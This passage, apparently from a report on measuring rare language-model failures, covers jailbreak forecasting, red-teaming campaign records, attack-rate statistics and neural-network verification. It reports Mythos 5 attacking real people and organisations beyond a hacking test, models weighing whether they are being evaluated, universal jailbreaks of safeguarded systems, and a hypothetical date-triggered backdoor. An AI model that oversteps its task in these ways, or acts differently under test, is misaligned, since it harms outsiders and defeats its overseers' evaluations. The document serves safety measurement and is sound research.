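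The forecast is sensitive to the few points used to make it. A line fitted to all ten points gives 6.5 per cent, but it would give 17 per cent if the highest measured probability had been about three times higher, and 3 per cent if it had been three times lower.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They measured how likely each prompt was to elicit one specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself, under 100,000 system prompts (the developer's standing instructions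 to the model).

The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all tested prompts, not just the top ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts likely to elicit a key word of the answer | 0.8 | 3.7 |
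| Chance that the harmful answer appears at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that make the model choose a misaligned action | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases with the straight-line method and 72 per cent with the normal distribution. A forecast that is too low may persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

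A harmful answer can take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that counted any reply containing the key word. They sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability would not rise above its level in the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. These forecasts were easier because they covered at most 10,000 prompts and the probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling.

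The forecasts were less useful for directing a red team. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. The forecasts tended to be too high here, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

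None of the tests went beyond 500,000 prompts, so nobody has checked the method at the billions of queries a large service receives. All of them also used evaluation and deployment prompts from the same distribution.

### Measuring small probabilities

These forecasts need an elicitation probability for every test prompt. Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of only one wording of a forbidden reply. Sampling can estimate the total across all wordings, but it can take thousands of replies per prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it always picked the most likely token, and at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent when 10,000 replies were sampled at random for each request.

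To reduce the cost, they used importance sampling. They added a vector to the model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse, sampled replies from this altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives reply $x$, $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered one does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

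$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot recommends an overdose in one in 10,000 replies to a certain prompt, and an altered copy does so in half its replies. A sample of 500 replies from the original has about a 5 per cent chance of containing any overdose recommendations, while 500 from the copy should contain about 250. Testers can estimate the original's failure rate from the copy's replies by weighting each failure by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. These weights average 0.0002, so 250 failures add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 replies gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

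The method works badly if the altered model fails in a different way from the original. If the altered model nearly always says "ten grams" while the original's rare mistake is "two tablets every three hours", the tester may never sample the original's mistake. Angell and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the alteration that best matched the original model's harmful replies in a trial sample. Their estimates agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. However, they compared the two sets of estimates only where 10,000 replies had produced at least one failure. They also report probabilities as low as $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which a sample of 10,000 replies cannot confirm.

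The estimates varied greatly with wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful reply was about one in eight million. For one of 25 paraphrases of that request, it was 28 per cent. A forecast therefore depends on the test set's phrasings as well as its subjects. Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their paraphrases to predict the worst of the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. The task was fairly easy, because the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split puts paraphrases of almost every request in both.

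Another approach is to extrapolate from models in which the failure is more common. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes blending the model of interest with an unsafe model in several proportions, testing the blends, and extending the trend to the model of interest. Suppose a blend with 60 per cent of the unsafe model fails in 10 per cent of tests, and one with 40 per cent fails in 1 per cent. If the failure rate keeps falling tenfold for each 20 points, the model of interest fails once in 10,000 tests. Each test can be a whole red-teaming campaign, which counts as a failure if it finds a harmful reply. The pattern is only an empirical regularity, though, and according to the post it may break down in other settings.

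### Estimating a probability without finding an example

All these methods start with particular prompts. A harder problem is to estimate how often random prompts make a model fail when none of the prompts tried has done so. Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input from a precisely defined distribution would make a small transformer rank a particular token as the most likely next token.

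Estimating the probability of a rare failure can be easier than finding an example of one. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. If a model misbehaves only when the scrambled input equals one particular string, nobody can feasibly find an input that triggers the failure. But anyone who can see how the model works can treat the scrambled bits as random and estimate the probability of failure as $2^{-256}$.

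The experiments used models with one, two and four layers, eight input distributions, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true values. They then compared two approaches that used far less computation:

- *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the target token more likely, then corrects for having searched.
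- *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses their activations to estimate how often rarer activations would produce the target token. The main version splits each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

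Importance sampling was more accurate than the activation-based methods, which the Center had hoped would do better. A commentator in *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* called this a negative result for the Center's approach, though not a conclusive one.

The ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a tester would not know those probabilities in practice.

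Parulekar and Liu introduced a score that works without the adjustment and a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, for example, a program might keep the 10% of its simulated activations that come closest to producing the target token, generate new ones at least as close, and repeat. Six rounds give $0.1^6$, or one in a million, but each round only involves events with a probability of about one in ten.

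When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better than the new method because its estimates tend to be too high. The new method also assumes a formula for the distribution of activations. On one set of hexadecimal text inputs, that formula fit poorly in the tail, which led to some severe underestimates.

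In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center reported a method that uses no samples, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). The method starts with a mathematical description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. In networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 inputs. A tester who ran that many random inputs would usually see no such event.

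The method is accurate because the random weights keep the activations close to a normal distribution. Training makes the weights far from random, so a pharmacy could not yet apply the method to its chatbot. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem and expect a solution to need a record of how training produced the weights.

### Estimating how many kinds of failure remain

A red team that has already found failures may want to know how likely it is to find a new kind. Software testers face the same question in fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, observed that ecologists had worked on this problem for decades. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest sees some species many times and others only once, and has to estimate how many species remain unseen. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to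 an insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

The Good–Turing estimate answers the question with a simple count. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt shows a new type is about

$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

If a red team makes 10,000 attempts and sees 12 types of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next attempt shows a new type is about 0.12 per cent. If the attempts are shuffled, the last one shows a type missing from all the others only if it is one of the 12 attempts that produced those failures, which happens 12 times in 10,000. The chance of a new type can only fall as the team finds more of them, so another 10,000 attempts should reveal at most about 12 more types.

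The estimate assumes that the attempts are independent draws from one distribution, but it assumes nothing about how many types exist or how common each one is. Fuzzers break the independence assumption because they generate new inputs by altering earlier ones that revealed something. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates still became more accurate as tests accumulated.

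Red-teamers may break the assumption more severely. When they discover a new jailbreak, they often try variants of it straight away. If they reproduce every new type of failure at least once, they will have seen no type exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero even if many types remain undiscovered. To avoid this, a team could count only attempts planned before it saw any results. The estimate also depends on how finely the team divides failures into types, and it does not measure how serious the undiscovered types are.

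If testers have found no failures, they can classify every reply by topic or behaviour instead. Any failure would then be a new type, so the chance of a new type is an upper limit on the chance of a failure, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out. If 12 types of reply each appear once in 10,000 independent attempts, the estimated chance of a new type is 0.12 per cent. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.03 per cent, so the species method is more useful for a team that has already found some failures.

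### The cost of the next discovery

The computing power needed for further discoveries grows quickly. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional vulnerability discovered within a fixed time multiplied the number of machines needed by a constant factor. Known vulnerabilities were much easier to find again, because doubling the machines halved the time. With 512 machines, a fuzzer could repeat in under a minute what one machine had found in nearly six hours.

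These figures are for simulated machines. Böhme and Falk ran each fuzzer at normal speed and divided the recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has one type of failure that appears once in 100 attempts, another that appears once in 1,000, another once in 10,000, and so on. A red team will probably see the first two within a few thousand attempts, but each further type will take about ten times as many attempts as the last. If the remaining types were all equally rare, the red team would find them at around the same time.

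Böhme and Falk apply the pattern to an attacker. Suppose Google stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, then finds five more in a month with 2.5 million and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines should find at most five others. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with five million machines, twice as many as Google, finds at least one at 15 per cent or less. But five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines is 0.75 per doubling, which gives about an even chance of finding at least one. By either estimate, a defender who searches first and fixes the bugs it finds has an advantage over an attacker who uses the same method.

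### Failures that leave no trace in the sample

Such trends can change without warning. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed the library LibXML2, progress followed one straight line and then a steeper one. Nothing in the first line indicated the change, and they needed three months of fuzzing to see the second line clearly.

An isolated failure is even harder to forecast. Suppose one customer message in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the pharmacy's chatbot recommend an overdose, and all other messages follow the line in the earlier example. There is a 98 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 test messages contains the phrase. If none does, the ten highest scores and the forecast based on them are the same as if the phrase did not exist. The pharmacy then expects about one forbidden reply a month but gets about 21. A Good–Turing estimate would not help, because it estimates how common unseen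 types are from the rare types that have already appeared.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day conversations would come close to triggering the change. Hilton therefore argues for examining the model's internals, since the mechanism that recognises the date must be somewhere in the weights. Methods for doing this have so far worked only on very small transformers and random networks, and a failure planted behind a cryptographic key could defeat them too.

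Attackers can also make a forecast obsolete by changing the distribution. The figure of 0.12 per cent is the chance that the same red team, using the same methods, finds a new type on its next attempt. If someone invents a new kind of jailbreak, the count has to start again. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming prompts. This could reveal a gradual rise before it causes harm, but it would give no warning of a new attack that works every time, because the first use would already be a failure.

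## What records of real red-teaming campaigns show

A forecast estimates what the same red team would find if it kept testing. Records of past campaigns show how much effort real teams needed and how often a new attacker succeeded after earlier ones had failed.

### Effort and findings

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by simulating attacks. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems provided forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

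Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went through several red-teaming campaigns before its release in 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic says these include classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to SC Media's summary, two of the campaigns were bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to find failures.

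*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology report from 智东西, describes another bounty, for a classifier that blocks dangerous biology questions. It also describes Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built from Claude.

| Campaign | Effort | What counted as a failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, earlier model | 10 minutes of expert time | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Found |
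| AISI, model released six months later | Over 7 hours of expert time | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse | Found |
| Fable 5, public bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Universal jailbreak | None, but two jailbreaks for specific tasks |
| Fable 5, private bounty | 2,000 submissions | Any jailbreak | None |
| 10a Labs, using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Help with creating ransomware | None |
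| Biology classifier, bounty | 430 hours over more than 7 weeks | A jailbreak for any of eight questions | One severe, three weaker |
| Anvil, cyberattack safeguards | 0.5 to 3.5 hours | A jailbreak for each of 24 pairings of task and model | All 24 |

A total of a thousand hours could mean ten experts working for 100 hours each or a thousand visitors trying for an hour each. The public bounty averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the attempts were probably slight variations on others. Attempts made this way are not independent, so the rule of three does not apply to them. If it did, 100,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak would give an upper limit of three in 100,000 on the chance that an attempt finds one.

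### Whether the time to a first failure has grown

In AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, to seven hours. Between the two releases, the companies added layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and put more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the expert.

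The increase is partly because the two times measure different tasks. Against the earlier model, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. Against the later model, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak. There is a similar gap in fuzzing, where finding known vulnerabilities again takes much less effort than discovering new ones. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes to find and apply it, until the developer blocked it.

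Two models are also too few to establish a trend. AISI reports that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some very recent systems, and that even a well-defended system is often much easier to jailbreak on topics other than biology. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, cannot fix a jailbreak in the copies people already have. Greater capability alone does not make models harder to attack either. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

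Attackers have also improved. In a test of whether a model would leak information about its reasoning, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find the first substantial leak, while Anvil needed 435. In the biology tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 of 24 settings and matched them in the remaining one. Anvil took less than 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*.

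The time to a first failure has therefore grown for one kind of attacker, a human expert attacking a well-defended model with biology requests. This supports a search claim about that attacker, and it is useful because many people who would spend ten minutes on an attack would not spend a working day. But AISI found a jailbreak in both searches, so the increase is not evidence that the later model had none. The claim also goes out of date when attackers get a tool like Anvil.

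### Campaigns that end before a failure

The 20-hour attempt at ransomware failed, so it shows only that this team would have needed more than 20 hours to find a jailbreak. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Medical studies also produce censored observations when they end while some patients are still alive.

Suppose three teams attack the pharmacy's chatbot. One gets a forbidden reply after two hours and another after six, while the third gives up after 20 hours. Leaving out the third team gives an average of four hours, which is too low because it discards the hardest search. Counting the third team as if it had succeeded at 20 hours gives 9.3, which is still too low. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate divides all the hours by the number of successes:

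$$\frac{2 + 6 + 20}{2} = 14 \text{ hours}$$

Under the same assumption, the rule of three also applies to hours. If a campaign of $T$ hours has no successes, the average time to a success is at least $T/3$, with 95 per cent confidence. For the 20-hour attempt, this lower bound is 6.7 hours. AISI's expert needed slightly longer than that for the later model, so the attempt gives no reason to think that Fable's safeguards were harder to break, even if we ignore the two teams' different goals.

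The public bounty's 1,000 hours give a lower limit of about 334 hours on the average time to a universal jailbreak. This limit applies to an average hour of an average participant's time. Five hundred people who each spend two hours may all try the same obvious ideas, so their total is weak evidence of what one expert would achieve in 1,000 hours. The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful, because attackers learn about a model as they work and may run out of ideas. If a team stops because it has run out of ideas, its next 20 hours would probably have been less productive than its first 20.

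Whether a campaign is censored can depend on the definition of failure. The public bounty ended without a universal jailbreak, but participants found two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, which SC Media quotes Anthropic as calling "simpler, more dual-use tasks". If any jailbreak counts as a failure, the campaign recorded two failures.

Fable 5's later history shows why a censored search should not count as a success for the defender. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak that emerged after the launch led to US export controls. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". If the classifier let one attempt in 100 through at random, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of getting past it. The protection is much stronger if the same few variants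 always get through and attackers do not know which ones they are.

People also disagree about which reports count as jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. In its *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it had not found evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity". This statement covers only what the company found at one level of severity, so any number of less serious jailbreaks could still exist.

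### Why campaigns cannot be ranked by success rate

The success rates of the public bounty and the biology bounty do not show which safeguard is stronger, because they are calculated differently. In the public bounty, 0.002 per cent of attempts succeeded. The biology bounty's rate of 50 per cent is the share of questions for which participants found a jailbreak (four of eight), and they could try each question repeatedly.

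Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same mistake in published research. They argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability, and that two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare their underlying probabilities and each rate measures its own probability accurately.

One example compares two ways of attacking the model Llama 2 13B. The first searches for a suffix to add to a harmful request, then samples a single reply. It succeeded on 31 per cent of requests. The second leaves the request unchanged, samples eight replies under each of 49 settings for randomness (392 in total), and uses the most harmful one. It succeeded on 89 per cent, and its inventors concluded that it was more effective. But even if each reply has only a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at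 least one of 392 will be, so much of the second method's advantage could come from the extra tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting, to separate the effect of the settings from that of the extra tries. About 20 per cent of individual replies were harmful at all but the most random settings. More of the requests got at least one harmful reply in 49 tries as the settings became more random.

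Both findings can be true because randomness spreads the risk over more requests. Suppose one request has a 40 per cent chance of a harmful reply and another has none. The average is 20 per cent, and trying each request 49 times will almost certainly produce a harmful reply to the first but none to the second. If the chances change to 35 and 5 per cent, the average stays the same, but 49 tries now also have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful reply to the second request.

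Repetition alone was almost as effective as the best jailbreak in an earlier comparison of 17 methods. That jailbreak succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Llama 2 7B, using about 50 tries for each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with high randomness, and got harmful replies to 83 per cent. The two experiments used different graders, so the five-point gap means little.

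Graders can also make equally safe models look different. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of forbidden replies, $s$ the share of these that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate is

$$s\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from the paper, two models each fail half the time, and the grader classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. Yet the grader reports an attack success rate of 60 per cent for the first model and 46 per cent for the second. It detects 90 per cent of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its acceptable replies. For the second model, it detects 76 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 16 per cent of acceptable replies. Testers therefore have to measure both kinds of error separately for each model, not just the grader's overall accuracy.

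The requests may not be harmful. The comparison of 17 methods included ten requests about political activities that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten. They judged seven to be borderline and two plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests does not show that a model is unsafe.

None of this matters if a red team only wants examples of failures to fix. One forbidden reply refutes the claim that the model never gives one, whatever the success rate.

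### Whether models behave the same way outside tests

A campaign's results can be accurate for its own runs and still mislead if the model behaves differently in use. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96 per cent of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

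This weakens the assumption that test runs are random draws from the runs that will occur in use. Testers can copy customers' messages exactly, but the model also receives instructions, files and tools, and these may look like a test. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, and in 96 per cent of them it considers the possibility that it is being tested. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its failure rate. But if the chatbot behaves differently whenever it considers this possibility, only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it does not, and the upper limit for such runs is 7.2 per cent.

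The 96 per cent figure does not show that suspicion changed what Mythos 5.2 did. A model can consider that it might be in a test, then decide that the situation is real or carry on as it would have anyway. It might also raise the possibility just as often in ordinary use, in which case suspicion would not distinguish tests from use.

Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. An investigator reviews transcripts of automated audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activations. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of being tested is linked to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that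 the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that awareness has on the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether to adjust a measured failure rate up or down.

In a test reported in August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked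 directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people.

A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore make it behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Testers could investigate this by running versions of the same task that differ only in how much they look like a test.

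The tested system can also differ from the released one in simpler ways. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in general releases, so nine in 43 does not measure how often Fable 5 fails for customers. In the ransomware attempt, 10a Labs attacked Fable's safeguards on a different model.

### Isolated strings or broad regions

AISI's experts jailbroke every system they tested, in one case in ten minutes, and their jailbreaks worked on many requests. These recorded failures look very different from the ones in the proofs about queries, which depend on a single secret string that blind attempts would almost never find.

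An attacker can find even a rare prompt quickly if wrong guesses give clues, so quick success does not by itself prove that failures are common. Anvil's 435 requests might reflect good use of such clues. Repeated sampling is better evidence that failures cover broad regions, because it involves no search. Llama 2 7B eventually gave harmful replies to most of the 160 requests without any change to their wording. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in about a fifth of the runs, though nobody was trying to make it do so.

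Stronger safeguards seem to make these regions smaller or harder to reach. This fits the simple model in which each type of failure is ten times as rare as the one before. Fixing the most common type raises the time to a first failure about tenfold, and fixing the next one too raises it about a hundredfold in total. A 40-fold increase therefore isn't evidence that few types remain.

The records cannot show how many isolated failures a model has, because red teams record only the failures they find. If a developer fixed every easy jailbreak, the next red team would probably find nothing, but any secret trigger in the model would still work.

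## Certificates for a limited set of inputs

Even when a red team finds no failures, most prompts remain untried. A certificate, which is a checked mathematical statement that a bounded claim or a rate claim holds, can cover the untried prompts if the claim is limited enough. Checking a network is NP-hard, so practical methods return "unknown" for some safe networks, cover only a small set of inputs, or accept a small, known chance of error.

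### Interval bounds by hand

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose the inputs to a layer have midpoints $c_j$ and half-widths $r_j$. Before the activation function, the total at neuron $i$ then has midpoint $m_i$ and half-width $s_i$:

$$m_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad s_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|\,r_j$$

A ReLU replaces any negative end of this range with zero. A complete pass costs about as much as running the network twice.

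Suppose the pharmacy's dose calculator has only two neurons. Its inputs are a customer's weight $w$ and age $a$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and its output $y$ is a daily dose in grams:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w + a), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(w - a), \qquad y = 1.7 + h_1 + h_2$$

Any output above 4 is forbidden. The table works through two boxes of allowed inputs.

| Quantity | $w$ and $a$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | $w$ and $a$ from 0 to 1 |
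|---|---|---|
| $w + a$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |
| $w - a$ | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1 to 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 2 |
| $h_2$ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| $y$ | 2.5 to 3.1 | 1.7 to 4.7 |
| Result | proved safe | unknown |

The network is safe on the larger box too, because its highest output there is 3.7. The output could reach 4.7 only if the first neuron received an age of 1 and the second an age of 0. The method allows this combination because it treats the two neurons' ranges as independent, even though both neurons receive the same age. In a deep network this overestimate grows from layer to layer, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything.

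### Splitting the uncertain neurons

The tool α,β-CROWN starts with tighter bounds. It replaces ranges with straight lines, which keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. If the total $z$ at a neuron lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For the second neuron on the larger box, this gives $h_2 \le (w - a + 1)/2$. The first neuron's total is never negative, so $h_1$ is exactly $w + a$. Adding them up gives

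$$y \le 2.2 + 1.5w + 0.5a \le 4.2$$

Part of the age now cancels, and the bound falls from 4.7 to 4.2. That is still above 4.

The next step, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. If $w \ge a$, the second neuron is active and $y = 1.7 + 2w$, which is at most 3.7. If $w < a$, it is inactive and $y = 1.7 + w + a$, which is also at most 3.7. The two cases cover the whole box, so the network is safe.

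Larger networks also need lines that bound each ReLU from below, and many slopes are valid. The α part of the tool adjusts these slopes to get the tightest final bound. The β part builds the condition for each case, such as $w \ge a$, into the bound calculation, so a graphics processor can work on many cases at once.

With $k$ uncertain neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, so the tool returns "unknown" if it has not finished by a time limit. Agarwal lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that run in polynomial time, which is true of one bounding pass but not of the search through cases. A small box leaves fewer cases because most neurons are either active or inactive throughout it, so the tool doesn't have to split them.

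The pharmacy can claim that the dose calculator's network, computed in exact arithmetic, returns at most 4 grams for every age and weight in the stated ranges. Unlike a chatbot, the calculator has input ranges that include every customer the pharmacy cares about, so there is no dispute over which inputs count as close.

### The 2026 verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, gives verifiers the same networks, properties and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the 2026 results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182 by finding a failing input. The time limits averaged 141 seconds per problem. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Its two developers built it in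 two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of problems.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turning advice obeys safety rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filter (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box around a sentence's variants | 418 | 662 | 0 |
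| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Small pixel changes leave the label unchanged | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Another set contained 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, converted into ReLU networks much as in the NP-hardness proof. Four tools solved all 100, so the construction used to prove worst-case hardness is manageable at this size.

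The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG16, yet the winner failed to solve more than a third of their problems. Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies uncertain numbers by one another and passes them through a softmax. The choice of problems matters too. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the people who proposed the transformer set left out images that a simple method could verify and images on which an attack had succeeded.

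Leaving out the successful attacks also makes it hard to catch a faulty verifier. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a failing input, and no tool found one for these problems. A program that printed "safe" 200 times would have earned the same score. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the organisers marked ten of its results on other problems as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, in a set designed to expose unsound verifiers. In the long term, the organisers want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

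Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but a deployed program rounds its numbers, so a proof with a tiny margin may not hold for it. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently.

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it to have tight bounds, but this lowers its accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images right. One network in the competition that was trained for tight bounds got 83.5 per cent right, and for 66.0 per cent of the images α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

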